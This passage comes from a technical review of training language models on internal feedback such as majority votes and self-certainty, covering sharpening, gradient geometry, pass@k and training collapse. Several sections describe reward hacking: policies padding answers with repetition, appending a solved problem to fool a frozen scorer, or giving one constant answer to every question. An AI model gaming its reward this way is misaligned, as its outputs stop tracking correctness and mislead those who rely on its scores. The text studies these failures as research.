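With $\beta = 1$, each round multiplies the odds by about 2.72. A majority answer with a probability of 0.40 starts at odds of 0.67. One fully optimised round raises the odds to 1.81, a probability of 0.64. If each later round starts from the policy produced by the previous one, the probability reaches 0.83 after the second round and 0.93 after the third. After $k$ rounds the odds are $e^{k/\beta}$ times their starting value, so the combined probability of the other answers shrinks towards zero by a nearly constant factor per round.

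The calculation doesn't depend on which answer is correct. Suppose the majority answer is wrong and the right answer starts close behind, at 0.35. All the answers except the majority one shrink by the same proportion, so after three rounds the right answer has fallen to 0.04.

Real updates cover only part of the distance to the optimum. The proof still holds if each update covers at least some fixed fraction of that distance and the most common answer never changes. With eight rollouts, the model's second most common answer can easily win the vote by chance. He, Zuo and colleagues checked the assumptions with 1,024 rollouts on each of four MATH problems. On each problem, the same answer won throughout, and its share rose from 7–15% to more than 98% in 50 steps.

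The result also depends on which reference model the penalty uses. In the proof, the reference is reset to the current policy at the start of each round. If it remained the original model, the probability in the example would stop at 0.64, however long training continued. In practice, keeping the original model as the reference offers little protection, because developers set $\beta$ far below 1 or drop the penalty. At $\beta = 0.005$, a single round could multiply the odds by $e^{200}$.

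He, Zuo and colleagues conclude that all internal rewards sharpen the model's initial distribution, but their theorem covers only voting. They sketch a similar argument for rewards that rise with a response's probability. They acknowledge that this argument does not extend to self-certainty, which can score an unlikely response above a likely one. The evidence that self-certainty sharpens the distribution is experimental.

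### Training on one problem at a time

He, Zuo and colleagues tested whether internal feedback corrects mistakes by training a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 random problems from MATH500. The reward was the length-normalised log-probability, not a vote. Each run lasted 100 epochs with eight rollouts at a time, and they tracked the model's greedy answer throughout.

In 22 of the 25 runs, training didn't change whether the model's answer was right, but it made the model more confident in that answer. In the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The outcome depended mostly on whether the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct. In the two runs that changed from wrong to right, that rollout was usually correct even though the greedy answer was wrong at first, much like the solution that begins with step B. These results fit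 the sceptic's argument well, and sharpening explains the exceptions.

The next experiment fits this explanation less well. He, Zuo and colleagues chose six problems on which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong, again trained on one at a time, and tested the model on two problems outside the training set. Both test answers changed from wrong to right, although the training had reinforced errors. This was the easiest possible test, because the first experiment had already shown that training could correct the answers to these two problems. Still, neither problem was used in training this time, so the improvement must have come from training on other problems.

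The same thing happened in a larger experiment, which used 32 problems from the DAPO collection, selected because the untrained model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps of training on votes, every label was still wrong, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC had risen. Some of the gain could come from better formatting, which voting rewards even when the winning answer is wrong.

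Zuo and colleagues' finding that a trained model can beat its own earlier votes is also hard to explain one problem at a time. More votes would not have closed the gap. With 1,024 answers per question, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 50.8%, and extra votes had almost stopped helping, while a single answer after training was right 68.1% of the time. (He, Zuo and colleagues give the benchmark as AIME 2024, but 68.1% is the score that Zuo and colleagues report for AMC.)

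### Many problems, one set of parameters

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains such results by arguing that what is true of single problems need not hold for training as a whole. GRPO adds up the contributions of many problems, 256 in the paper's main runs, and makes one change to the parameters they all share. Each contribution is a *gradient*, a list of numbers, one per parameter, that describes how to make the rewarded responses more likely. A gradient can be pictured as an arrow with a length and a direction. The cosine between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

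They measured how much of the change in a problem's output comes from that problem's own gradient. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, the share was between 0.09% and 0.38% on two Qwen3 models, and it was 0.83% on a Llama model in batches of 64. Most of the change therefore comes from the other problems, but these shares understate the effect of a problem's own gradient. The measure of change grows with the square of the step (a step one-tenth the size changed the output about one-hundredth as much), so a share of 0.38% corresponds to a push about 6% as strong as that of the whole batch.

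A wrong label on one problem therefore does limited damage to the model's accuracy on that problem. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. Premise 2 was true of all 76, since the reward favoured the model's existing mistake. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the update based on votes nevertheless raised expected accuracy on 82% of them.

Whether this works in general depends on how the wrong labels combine. Wilson and colleagues split the update from majority votes, $G_{\text{vote}}$, into a part along the update that gold answers would have given, $G_{\text{gold}}$, and a remainder $E$ at right angles to it:

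$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-s)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E$$

The number $s$ is the *shrinkage*, the fraction of the gold update that is missing from the vote-based update. The *misdirection* is $R = \|E\|/\|G_{\text{gold}}\|$, the size of the sideways part relative to the gold update. An update with a shrinkage of 0.4 and no misdirection points in the same direction as the gold update but is only 60% as long. A higher learning rate can make up for shrinkage, but changing the learning rate cannot correct misdirection.

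A hundred arrows of length 1 in unrelated directions add up to an arrow of length about 10. If they all point the same way, the total is 100. Wrong labels behave similarly. Let $\varepsilon$ be the fraction of the $B$ problems in a batch whose majority answer is wrong. Let $\rho_e$ be the average alignment between the errors on different problems, and $\rho_g$ the alignment between their gold gradients. If $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical lengths of an error and a gold gradient, then

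$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}.$$

Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, the lengths are equal and $\rho_g = 0.02$, a value close to what Wilson and colleagues measured on Qwen3-4B-Base. If the errors are not aligned with one another, the misdirection is 0.48 in a batch of 16, 0.22 in a batch of 256 and 0.08 in a batch of 2,560. If the errors are as well aligned as the gold gradients, the misdirection is 0.35 in a batch of 256 and never falls below 0.3, however large the batch.

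Random mistakes in the rewards are the simplest case of unrelated errors. If a grader flips each reward $r$, which is either 0 or 1, with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected reward is $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)r$. Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant $\varepsilon$, so on average the update is the gold update multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. For example, flipping 20% of the rewards at random shrinks the average update to 60% of its length without changing its direction.

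### Shared errors

Wilson and colleagues tested this on five models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They stored a compressed gradient for every response, so they could calculate the update any reward would have produced from the same responses.

Gold updates from two separate halves of the problems had cosines of only 0.37 to 0.84 with each other, because much of each gradient is specific to its problem. To correct for this, Wilson and colleagues divided the cosine between vote and gold updates by the geometric mean of the gold-with-gold and vote-with-vote cosines. A corrected cosine of 1 means that two rewards push the model in the same direction on average, though sampling error can take the estimate slightly above 1. For majority votes, the corrected cosine was between 1.00 and 1.01 on all five models.

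Other rewards did worse. These are results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

| Reward | Rewards that differ from gold | Corrected cosine with gold |
|---|---|---|
| Gold, 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Gold, 20% flipped by a shared rule | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Gold, 30% flipped by a shared rule | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Learned reward model | n/a | 0.98 |
| Intuitor (self-certainty) | n/a | 0.90 |
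| Length of the response | n/a | −0.42 |

The shared rule marked the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. It made as many mistakes as the random flips, but nearly all of them pushed the policy towards shorter responses, whatever the problem. A labelling error that pushes the model the same way on many problems is a *shared error*. By contrast, if the majority answers to a hard geometry problem and a hard counting problem are both wrong, reinforcing those answers pulls the parameters in unrelated directions.

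Confidence rewards are more vulnerable to shared errors because they favour a confident style on every problem. Intuitor's cosine ranged from 0.54 on Qwen2.5-7B to 0.95 on Qwen3-4B-Base. Much of that gap comes from response length, and correcting for length raised the 7B model's cosine to 0.96. The corrected cosines for the two Llama models were only 0.76 and 0.79. But when Zhao and colleagues trained one, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with Intuitor, it achieved about 90% of the gain that training with gold answers produced on GSM8K and MATH500. A cosine somewhat below 1 at the start of training therefore does not reliably predict the final score.

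The near-perfect result for votes leaves out groups in which every rollout is right or every rollout is wrong, because gold answers give no update to compare with. Wilson and colleagues excluded 92 of 256 groups on Qwen3-4B-Base for this reason. Votes still update the model on many of these groups. Including them left the average direction almost unchanged, at 0.99, but raised the misdirection within the batch from 0.43 to 0.75. These groups include the problems that the model fails every time, where a vote can only reward a wrong answer.

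### The advantage that gold answers keep

If training on votes changes a model in the same way as training on gold answers, the two should produce similar accuracy. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with each, from the same start and with identical problems at every step, and tested both versions on MATH-500 after 20 steps. The accuracy of a single answer rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with gold answers. The accuracy of a majority vote over 64 answers rose from 0.747 to 0.772 with votes and to 0.845 with gold answers. Training on votes therefore produced about 90% of the single-answer gain from gold answers, but only about a quarter of the majority-vote gain.

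Some majority answers improved after training on votes. Of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training, and 13 of those (20%) had a right one afterwards. Wilson and colleagues would expect 7% from drawing a new sample of answers. The model had not trained on these problems, so the corrections cannot be explained by assuming that training on a problem affects only that problem. The numbers are small, though, and training on gold answers clearly changed more of the majority answers.

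Larger batches do not seem to close the gap. Doubling the batch to 512 problems left a gap of similar size after ten steps, though that gap could be due to chance. The errors in the updates may instead build up over many steps, because they share a small component that hardly matters in any one update. Errors from different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, much lower than the 0.40 for gold gradients but well above the 0.001 for random rewards.

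The runs lasted only 26 steps, so they provide little evidence about long runs, in which accuracy on voted labels often rises and then falls. They also used a single Qwen model, from a family that improves even with some meaningless rewards. Labels from the frozen starting model were almost as accurate as fresh votes after 20 steps, but they produced only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for fresh votes. This conflicts with Shafayat and colleagues' earlier finding that fixed labels worked about as well as fresh ones over a whole run.

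A narrower version of the sceptic's argument holds. When a model gets a problem wrong, internal feedback does not identify the right answer. But if the model's preferences are right on enough other problems, training on those can improve skills it also needs for the one it failed. All the information about correctness still comes from the model's initial knowledge, so nothing corrects an error that it makes across many problems. Wilson and colleagues expect gold answers to help most against these errors, such as widely held misconceptions, but they did not test this.

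### New facts and old ones

"Learning" can mean acquiring a fact, using known facts more reliably, or becoming able to solve problems the model couldn't solve before. The chance that internal feedback will help is very different for each.

Rewarding a model's own confidence or votes cannot teach it the date of an event that its training data never mentioned, because neither signal depends on the event. Even a gold answer teaches facts poorly when it is used only as a reward. The reward indicates only whether the model's guess was right, so the model has to produce the date before training can reinforce it. Supervised fine-tuning on a sentence that contains the date works much better.

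Even with gold answers, reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with the models they started from. All 20 were trained with rewards for correct final answers, starting from models that already reasoned at length. Yang split each gain in pass@1 into finishing before the token limit, being right once finished, and *reach*, which counts problems that one model solves and the other gets wrong in all eight tries. Gains and losses in reach offset each other.

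When the limit was tight, 82% of the change came from finishing more often. When the starting model already finished nearly every time, the trained model was right more often in all 16 cases. Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and maths problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and only 3.5% of those wins held up on resampling or reading. Eight tries are too few to show that a model cannot solve a problem, but this should make reach look larger than it is, so the low figure is more convincing.

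Internal feedback can plausibly deliver much of the same gain in reliability. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, it nearly did.

### The dispute over pass@k

Researchers disagree much more about whether reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a model solves. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards in maths, code and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one try at each (pass@1), but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a 32B base model was ahead of its trained version by about nine points at 128 tries.

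A model with that many tries could reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems. They concluded that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions, widened that range. If rewards based on gold answers cannot widen it, a reward that at best imitates them is very unlikely to.

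Later work has weakened both halves of that conclusion. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Chen Yang (2026) argues that a crossing of two pass@k curves can be a measurement artifact. Neighbouring points on a curve reuse the same rollouts, so chance can shift a whole stretch of it up or down. Token limits also matter, because base models tend to write long, unfocused responses. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model was cut off in 31% of its attempts, compared with 12% for its trained version.

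Of nine public models tested at the usual token limits, only one showed statistically supported evidence of falling behind its base model as the number of tries increased, and that result was no longer significant after correcting for testing several models. Yang then tested four models, two of them from the original nine, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens on 1,060 competition problems kept separate from one model's training data. The two 1.5B models fell behind their base model somewhere between 11 and 63 tries, while the two 7B models showed no statistically supported loss.

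The real losses came from a small minority of problems. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, one 1.5B model solved the first in 105 attempts and the second in none. On average, training helped with hard problems, but on 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve, the trained model settled on a single wrong answer, often the base model's most common one. This happened even though these models had trained on correct answers, which suggests that shared parameters can spread damage between problems as well as improvement.

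*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) describes that trade-off in a theorem that models training as shifting probability between strategies that many problems share. When different strategies suit different problems, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. The model may still be able to solve that problem, and the same update may make it able to solve others.

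Training can teach a model to solve new problems while it loses the ability to solve others. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), ordinary GRPO newly solved 5.4% of problems and lost 6.3% that the base model could solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a model had failed in all 256 tries and found that standard training made some of them solvable, while the model became unable to solve some other problems. A falling pass@256 therefore does not show that a model has learned nothing new.

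Sometimes the gains are much larger than the losses. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27B model to write formal specifications for programs. With 256 tries, the model solved 96.3% of the test problems, compared with 85.7% for the fine-tuned model it started from. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed only one that the starting model solved. A different training objective can also help. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 4B model trained this way solved three AIME 2025 problems that neither the base model nor its GRPO-trained version solved. Both of those models assigned very low probability to the successful solutions, which is some evidence that the solutions were new rather than merely rare.

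All these experiments used verifiable rewards, and there is less direct evidence on internal feedback. After ten steps on the hardest MATH-500 problems, Wilson and colleagues' models had a pass@64 of 86.2% when trained on votes and 85.5% when trained on gold answers, so votes had not narrowed the models' range any more than gold answers had. But ten steps is very early, and Song and colleagues saw pass@k fall for large $k$ over repeated rounds of self-training.

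Majority voting may also work poorly on the hardest problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training should protect rare correct answers separately from strengthening reliable ones. A majority vote instead discourages rare correct answers, because one that appears once in 16 rollouts earns 0 while a popular wrong answer earns 1. Training with a gold answer would reward that single success heavily.

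A model also learns nothing from gold answers when all its rollouts are wrong. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with three rounds of training. In each round, the researchers found the limit of what a model could solve in 256 tries, fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and then ran GRPO with gold answers. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Majority voting would have given a wrong label to every problem that the models always failed.

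## How training on confidence breaks down

Most of the gains described so far come from short runs. For example, one pass through the 7,500 problems in Zhao and colleagues' main experiments takes only about 58 updates. If training on internal feedback continues, accuracy usually falls again. *Collapse* is the stage at which the internal reward keeps rising while accuracy falls sharply.

### Rise and fall

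He, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the roughly 17,000 maths problems in the DAPO collection, once with rewards based on majority votes and once with rewards based on gold answers. On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, the model trained on votes at first matched or beat the one trained on gold answers, but its accuracy later fell. The researchers also tracked *reward accuracy*, the share of rollouts that get the same reward from the vote as they would from a gold answer. Reward accuracy fell while the average reward kept rising, so the model's rollouts increasingly agreed on wrong answers.

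To find out whether better settings would prevent this, they varied the sampling temperature, mini-batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts for five rewards: majority votes, self-certainty, token-level entropy, length-normalised log-probability, and the plain probability of the whole response. Accuracy eventually fell under nearly every setting. A long run that combined the most helpful settings still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

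The decline can start much earlier. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on MATH with three confidence rewards. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps, then fell, eventually below its starting level. At 128 problems per update, 20 steps cover only a third of the training set. Instruction-tuned models had little to gain, so longer training mostly lowered their accuracy.

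These results are hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' scores for Qwen2.5-3B, which were still well above the starting level at the end of training. Both groups used the same problems, the same number of problems per update and the same KL penalty, so small differences in set-up evidently matter a good deal. Zhao and colleagues' model did score slightly higher after ten updates than at the end, which is consistent with an early peak.

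He, Zuo and colleagues call collapse a fundamental limitation rather than an engineering problem. This claim goes somewhat beyond their evidence, since they tuned the settings on only one small model and some other models have held up. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math, which had already trained on a lot of mathematics, kept improving throughout. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that majority voting on 1,024 problems improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in both maths and science. The other models failed to improve or improved only for a time, and self-certainty led to collapse in every setting tested. A strong starting model can therefore delay collapse, perhaps for longer than any run so far has lasted, but it does not make every internal reward safe.

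### Short answers, repetition and constant answers

How a model fails depends partly on what the reward measures. When He, Zuo and colleagues used the probability of the whole response as the reward, which favours short responses, the model became more confident but its answers became too brief.

A model can raise rewards that average over tokens, such as token-level entropy and length-normalised log-probability, by adding predictable text, and the easiest text to predict is a repeat of an earlier passage. Suppose a 200-token solution has an average entropy of 0.4. If the model then repeats itself for another 200 tokens with an average entropy of 0.02, the average for the whole response falls to 0.21, which raises the reward although the solution is no better. In the same experiments, both rewards led the model to pad its responses with repetition.

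Self-certainty and majority voting declined more slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data. Majority voting depends only on the final answer, so the policy gains nothing from choosing predictable words. The researchers suggest that self-certainty causes a slower decline because it compares each distribution with a uniform one instead of directly maximising probability. But this ranking did not hold in other experiments. Self-certainty did worse than voting in Rahman and colleagues' tests and declined most steeply of four confidence rewards on programming problems.

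The programming results come from Jin and colleagues, who trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had learned to reason at length from a larger model's solutions. They used 6,753 competition problems and compared the four confidence rewards with GRPO on real tests. By step 100, the two approaches had produced very different models:

| Measure | Step 10 | Real tests, step 100 | Confidence rewards, step 100 |
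|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | about 7,300 | about 5,300 | 731–1,049 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 24.5 | 30.6–36.2 |
| Density of reasoning words | 12.5 | 11.4 | 4.2–5.3 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.017–0.030 |

All four confidence rewards were averages over tokens, so they did not directly favor short responses. A likely reason the responses shrank is that long reasoning contains many high-entropy points, where the model could continue in several ways. Words such as "wait" and "but" tend to occur there. Skipping the reasoning and writing only the program removes these points and raises the average confidence.

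Zhang and colleagues attribute both the rise and the fall to the model's declining use of words that signal a change of direction. At first, a base model hesitates so much that it may run out of space before giving an answer, and fewer changes of direction help it finish. Later, it stops reconsidering its first idea, even when that idea is wrong. In Qwen3-1.7B, the frequency of these words on MATH500 fell steadily from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps. In Qwen3-4B, however, it fell from 0.053 to 0.044 in the first 20 steps, then stayed about the same, so a further loss of these words cannot explain a decline that begins after step 20.

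In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the model trained on token-level entropy peaked at 16.6% on LiveCodeBench at step 30, while the model trained with real tests reached 15.4% by step 100. The model trained on self-certainty fell to 9.3% by step 200. Response length also changed in different directions depending on the number of rollouts per problem. With 16 rollouts, three of the four rewards eventually led to responses that nearly filled the 8,192-token limit, with entropy close to zero. With 8 or 12, the same rewards led to very short responses. Developers who use response length as a warning sign therefore need to watch for both increases and decreases.

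The simplest way to exploit majority voting is to give every question the same answer. Suppose a model answers "What is 7 × 8?" with eight rollouts that all end in 0. The vote is unanimous, so all eight earn the full reward of 1, and the same would happen with any other question. GRPO then can't correct the model, because a group with equal rewards produces no update. Rahman and colleagues saw Qwen2.5-3B move towards this state when they trained it on science questions. Majority voting brought temporary gains, but after 500 steps the policy was converging on a single output and its accuracy collapsed.

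### A scorer that changes with the policy

Zhao and colleagues argued that Intuitor avoids reward hacking because it computes self-certainty with the current policy, which changes with every update. They tested this by scoring with a frozen copy of the starting model instead. Around step 100, the policy learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. This extra text was very predictable to the frozen model, so the reward rose while responses grew longer and accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable when the current policy did the scoring.

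The experiment shows that a frozen scorer is easy to exploit, but later results contradict the claim that updating the scorer prevents hacking. In the studies by He, Zuo and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Jin and colleagues, all the confidence rewards came from the current policy, and they still led to decline or collapse. Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song co-wrote both the Intuitor paper and the code study, so a rival group's careless implementation of self-certainty is unlikely to explain the results.

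Using the model being trained to score its own responses creates a feedback loop. Each update makes the responses it was most confident in more likely, and the updated model then scores the next batch. Jin and colleagues found that training on self-certainty raised the model's confidence in both correct and incorrect programs and narrowed the gap between them. The reward depends on that gap. As it narrows, differences in confidence become a weaker signal of correctness, but GRPO still rescales them to a standard size.

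Freezing the model that supplies the reward works differently when the reward comes from votes. Shafayat and colleagues found that training was more stable with labels from the untrained model. Each label is a fixed answer to one question, so a policy that gave the same answer to every question would earn little. A frozen confidence scorer rates any text, so training can still push the policy toward text that the scorer overrates.

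The one clear exception among the programming results came when Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a limit of 16,000 tokens. Rewarding self-certainty raised its score on one version of LiveCodeBench to 41.5%, compared with 34.6% for real tests, and the lead lasted until training ended at step 105. On a newer version of the benchmark, the two rewards did equally well. Model size alone does not explain this, because all four confidence rewards led to collapse in a 7B coding model, where the best reached 17.1% and real tests reached 22.1%. In the smaller reasoning model with the longer limit, even a random reward (15.2%) did better than the best confidence reward (14.5%).

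### Why more problems can make collapse likelier

He, Zuo and colleagues found that rewarding agreement with the majority vote led to reward hacking when the training set was larger, although more data usually makes a model more robust. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on each of several random subsets of the DAPO problems, ranging in size from 32 to 16,384. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but the policy hacked the reward with 512 or more. Repeating the runs on 32, 128 and 512 problems with different random seeds gave the same pattern. They tested no sizes between 128 and 512, so the threshold for this model could lie anywhere in that range.

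Repeating the same problems too often cannot be the cause. Each step used 32 problems, so a model trained on only 32 saw each one 600 times, while a model trained on 16,384 saw each about once. The researchers suggest that training on a small set changes the model's answers to those problems without changing its general behaviour much. As evidence, they report that the KL divergence from the starting model reached only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. A twofold difference seems rather small to explain why some runs never collapse and others always do.

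Ding (2026) gives a more precise explanation in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, in which two effects of training compete. On each problem, the vote makes the model more confident in the answer it already prefers, as He, Zuo and colleagues' theorem describes. At the same time, any preference that affects all the problems at once can grow until it overrides the model's answers to individual problems.

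The model in the theory has $N$ problems, each with two possible answers, plus and minus. If the policy answers plus with probability $p$, its logit is $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero when the policy is undecided. The logit for problem $i$ has two parts:

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

Here $u_i$ is specific to that problem, while $v$ affects every problem with a strength set by the coupling $\lambda$. In a language model, $v$ could be a preference for short answers or for a particular number.

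With three votes per problem, the average push that training gives to a logit is

$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

The push is towards plus if the policy already prefers plus, and towards minus if it prefers minus. Since the problems share $v$, each logit also moves because of what happens on the others:

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\overline{F}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\overline{F}$ is the average push over all the problems. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows because each problem comes up less often. The second does not, because every problem in every batch contributes to $v$.

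Suppose the policy favours plus on half the problems and minus on the other half, with equal confidence. The pushes on $v$ then cancel. If chance moves $v$ slightly towards plus, the policy becomes more confident on the first half and less confident on the second. While the logits are between −1.32 and 1.32 ($p$ between 0.21 and 0.79), greater confidence means a stronger push, so the pushes towards plus outweigh those towards minus and $v$ moves further towards plus. Outside that range, greater confidence weakens the push and the imbalance fades.

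Each problem therefore needs to leave this range before the shared preference takes over. The more problems there are, the longer that takes. The critical number is approximately

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln[F^*/F(a)]}$$

where $a$ is the initial size of the logits, $\delta$ is the size of the first chance imbalance, and $F^* \approx 0.096$ is the strongest push, which occurs at the edge of the range.

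With $a = 0.5$, the policy initially gives its preferred answer 62% of the time and $F(a)$ is about 0.058. If $\delta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the critical number is $4.61/(0.04 \times 0.514)$, or about 220 problems. (Solving the equations numerically gives about 175, because the formula leaves out a constant.) Doubling the coupling cuts the formula's estimate to 56. Raising $a$ to 1, which raises the initial 62% to 73%, increases the estimate to about 2,000. A policy that starts outside the range should not collapse this way, however many problems there are.

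The theory fits several earlier results. Zuo and colleagues trained a specialised maths model on the 500 problems of MATH-500 without a collapse, and such a model probably starts out more confident than Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, accuracy collapsed when the model trained on the harder DAPO problems, but training on 12,000 easier problems from MATH reached the same peak accuracy as training with gold answers. The theory also explains why large batches may not help. Wilson and colleagues showed that unrelated errors average out, but a preference that affects every problem is a shared error and does not. In Ding's simulations, making the batch 16 times larger raised the critical number only 2.2-fold.

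Ding also tested the theory on a small neural network that had to tell whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. One version, whose design removed nearly all the shared preference, collapsed in none of 168 runs. After he added a strong shared preference back, it collapsed in 335 of 336 runs. This is good evidence that the shared preference causes collapse in such a network.

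Predicting which networks will collapse is harder. A forecast from measurements taken before reinforcement learning was correct in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been correct in 73%. One network collapsed in 17 of 42 runs even though its initial confidence should have protected it. Forecasting is difficult partly because the coupling changes during training. Ding did not test any pretrained language model, so the formula explains how a threshold can arise, but developers cannot yet use it to determine how many problems are safe.

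### Collapse as a test of the starting model

He, Zuo and colleagues use collapse to choose which model to train. Their *Model Collapse Step* is the first step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% during training on majority votes. By then, nearly every rollout earns a reward for a wrong answer. A model that takes longer to collapse favors correct answers more often, so it should also gain more from ordinary training on gold answers.

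They tested this on seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. The models that lasted longer before collapsing also tended to gain more on AIME 2024 when trained on gold answers, and the measure predicted those gains better than the gap between pass@256 and pass@1 did. With settings chosen to bring on collapse quickly, the seven runs took a total of 662 steps and an estimated 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models on gold answers.

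The correlation is based on only seven models. Three collapsed within 22 steps, while the other four lasted at least 112. Much of the correlation may come from the difference between these two groups, so it may be less useful for choosing between two good candidates.

Finding the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% requires gold answers, because reward accuracy compares each voted reward with the reward from a gold answer. The researchers state that the measure needs no gold answers, but that is true only of the training. Agreement among rollouts can be measured without gold answers, but it approaches 100% whether the model settles on right or wrong answers.

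Their comparison of related models suggests that entropy is a poor substitute. Qwen2.5-1.5B began with higher entropy than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a version with further training on worked reasoning. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost nearly all its reward accuracy by step 200, while the distilled model stayed above 80% throughout. Zhang and colleagues had found that models with high initial entropy gain the most from internal feedback. Both findings could be true, because a base model has more to gain from learning to finish and format its answers but has fewer reliable preferences to guide training after that.

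The second model is the one that collapsed within 100 steps in Jin and colleagues' main programming experiments. Those experiments differed from the mathematics study mainly in their subject, their use of confidence instead of votes, and their lack of a KL penalty. A model that withstands training on votes in mathematics may still collapse under another internal reward.

### Attempts to prevent collapse

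The best direct evidence is for training on **small sets of test problems**. When He, Zuo and colleagues trained a model on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, its accuracy rose and then stayed level, and it also improved on AIME 2024, which it was not trained on. The approach suits someone with a fixed set of questions to answer, though sampling and voting without training gives much of the same benefit. Confidence rewards are less dependable on code. When Jin and colleagues trained on the 279 problems of a LiveCodeBench test set, responses still became short, but it took longer. Accuracy fell from 16% to 10% with self-certainty and held at about 14% with token-level entropy.

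**Early stopping** keeps the initial gain, but no fixed stopping point works for every run. The decline began after about 20 steps in one study, between steps 30 and 50 in another, and much later in the most stable runs. Testing the model on a hundred held-out problems with trusted answers would reveal a collapse, but when accuracy is near 50% the standard error is about five percentage points, so a slow decline could go unnoticed for some time.

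Stopping confidence training too late can do lasting damage. Jin and colleagues took models from different points in the self-certainty run and trained each for 40 more steps on real tests. The model from step 50 reached 15.1%, about the same as one trained on real tests from the start (15.4%), but the model from step 105 reached only 12.0%. Models trained on token-level entropy recovered to 14.8% from the same late point. The models that switched early needed fewer real tests, but none clearly beat a model trained on real tests throughout. In Zhao and colleagues' mathematics experiment, by contrast, a first pass with self-certainty did improve the result.

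Developers could also **give rewards only on selected problems**. Shafayat and colleagues did this successfully by keeping the DAPO problems on which the untrained model's answers agreed most. Ding's theory could explain why this worked, since it holds that problems on which the model is already fairly sure do not amplify a shared preference. Ding proposes training on those problems first and adding the others later, but has not tested this. However, selecting by agreement also keeps problems the model consistently gets wrong, and it leaves out many of the hard problems a model could learn most from.

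**Co-rewarding** has the model answer both the original question and a reworded version. In He, Zuo and colleagues' summary, a response earns one point for matching the majority answer to the original and another for matching the majority answer to the reworded version. This should help when a mistake depends on how the question is phrased, but not when the model makes the same mistake on both versions. A model that answered 0 to everything would earn both points.

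**A KL penalty** only slows the decline, at least at the strengths researchers have tried. Jin and colleagues report an accuracy of 13.0% for a self-certainty run with a penalty of 0.005 and 9.3% for a run without it. The first figure is from step 80 and the second from step 200, so the comparison overstates the penalty's benefit. For the other rewards, the penalty changed final accuracy by between −1.2 and +0.8 points. A much stronger penalty would presumably prevent collapse, but it would also prevent most of the learning.

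An entropy bonus can act on the answers to a whole batch instead of on each response. Ding adds $\beta H(\bar{p})$ to the training objective, where $\bar{p}$ is the average probability of a plus answer across the batch and $H$ is its entropy. The bonus is highest when half the answers are plus and half are minus, so the model can still become confident on each problem but gets a smaller bonus if it gives the same answer to all of them. The theory predicts that any $\beta$ above 0.5 will stop the model from drifting towards a single answer.

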